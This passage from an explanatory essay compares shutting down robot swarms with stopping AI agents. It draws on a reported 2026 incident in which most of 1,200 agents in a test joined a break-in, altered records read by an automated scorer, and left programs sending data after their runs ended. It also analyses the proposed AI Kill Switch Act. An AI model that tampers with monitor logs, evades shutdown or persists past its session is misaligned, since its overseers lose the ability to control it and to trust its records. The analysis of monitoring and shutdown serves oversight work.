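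Operators can limit how often each agent acts. If each of 1,200 agents may take one action per minute, the group can take at most 36,000 actions during a 30-minute delay. At one action per second, the maximum is 2.16 million. A rate limit gives people time to respond, but unlike a braking distance, it doesn't limit how much harm one action can do.

**Reasoning about the monitor.** A faulty robot doesn't try to look healthy, although a robot under an attacker's control might. The agents at OpenAI believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their actions. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in altering those records, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. All the alterations it found were small. In the cases METR examined, the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people.

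OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The two reports may be referring to different records. Either way, an assessor should not rely on a log that the monitored agents could have changed.

Methods designed for Byzantine robots allow for strategic behaviour, but not for a hostile majority. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. When most agents are hostile, an operator needs evidence from records that the agents can't write to, such as traffic records kept on a separate system.

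### Stopping agents on a company's servers

In one respect, AI agents are much easier to stop than robots. A hosted agent runs on servers that a company controls, and it needs them for every step. Turning off the model works like ending a heartbeat signal with a one-step timeout, and it stops the agents whether or not they cooperate. A drone behind a hill carries its own computer and battery, so it can keep flying without the operator.

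This applies only while the company controls every copy. If other people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't turn off their copies. Even inside OpenAI, staff found another checkpoint six days after reporting that the model family's workloads had shut down. Their report had the same weakness as a confirmation that covers only the drones that received the order.

The other difficulty is that the agents' traces, which include passwords, accounts, files and running programs, remain after the agents have stopped. METR describes automatic programs that agents set up to keep sending information to the board after their runs had ended. A complete stop therefore has to include cancelling the passwords, removing the accounts and closing the shared storage, as the responders did on 20 July. Some traces may be on other companies' computers, and the operator needs those companies' help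 to remove them.

Like robots, agents have to reach a safe state when they are stopped. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable. Its designer has to decide in advance whether it should freeze, finish the current step or undo its changes. An immediate freeze is clearly best for agents that are attacking another company. If agents run an essential service, the operator also needs a backup that can take over.

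### The AI Kill Switch Act

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to be able to shut down their models. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) to change this. The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, but only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

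The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules that require these companies to:

- maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down
- report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown order, concealment from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

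After such an incident, the department could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The department would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

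The bill deals well with one problem from robot swarms by requiring the department to verify the company's confirmation through an audit, an inspection or technical records. In writing the rules, the department would also have to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a system down or switching to a backup, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

Other parts of the bill are less precise than a swarm engineer would want. The company must act "as soon as practicable", which is not a testable deadline. The bill doesn't explicitly require companies to list every copy of a model or remove what its agents have left behind. Companies must also preserve the weights, which is useful for an investigation but leaves a copy that somebody has to keep secure after every shutdown.

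The bill might not have covered the July break-in, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents it as one of the problems the bill addresses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began inside a test. Lawyers could argue that the exception ends when agents leave the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the opposite reading is also possible.

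The main model also had not been released. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The text is less clear, because it defines a covered technology by its computing cost and mentions availability to others only in the definition of a covered company. If Congress wants the law to apply to incidents like this one, it should clarify both points in the bill.

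In late November, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, whose party had just elected him to its fourth-highest post in the House, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. A separate Senate effort had no clearer prospects. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Kennedy was about to present his own version, with no timetable for a vote.
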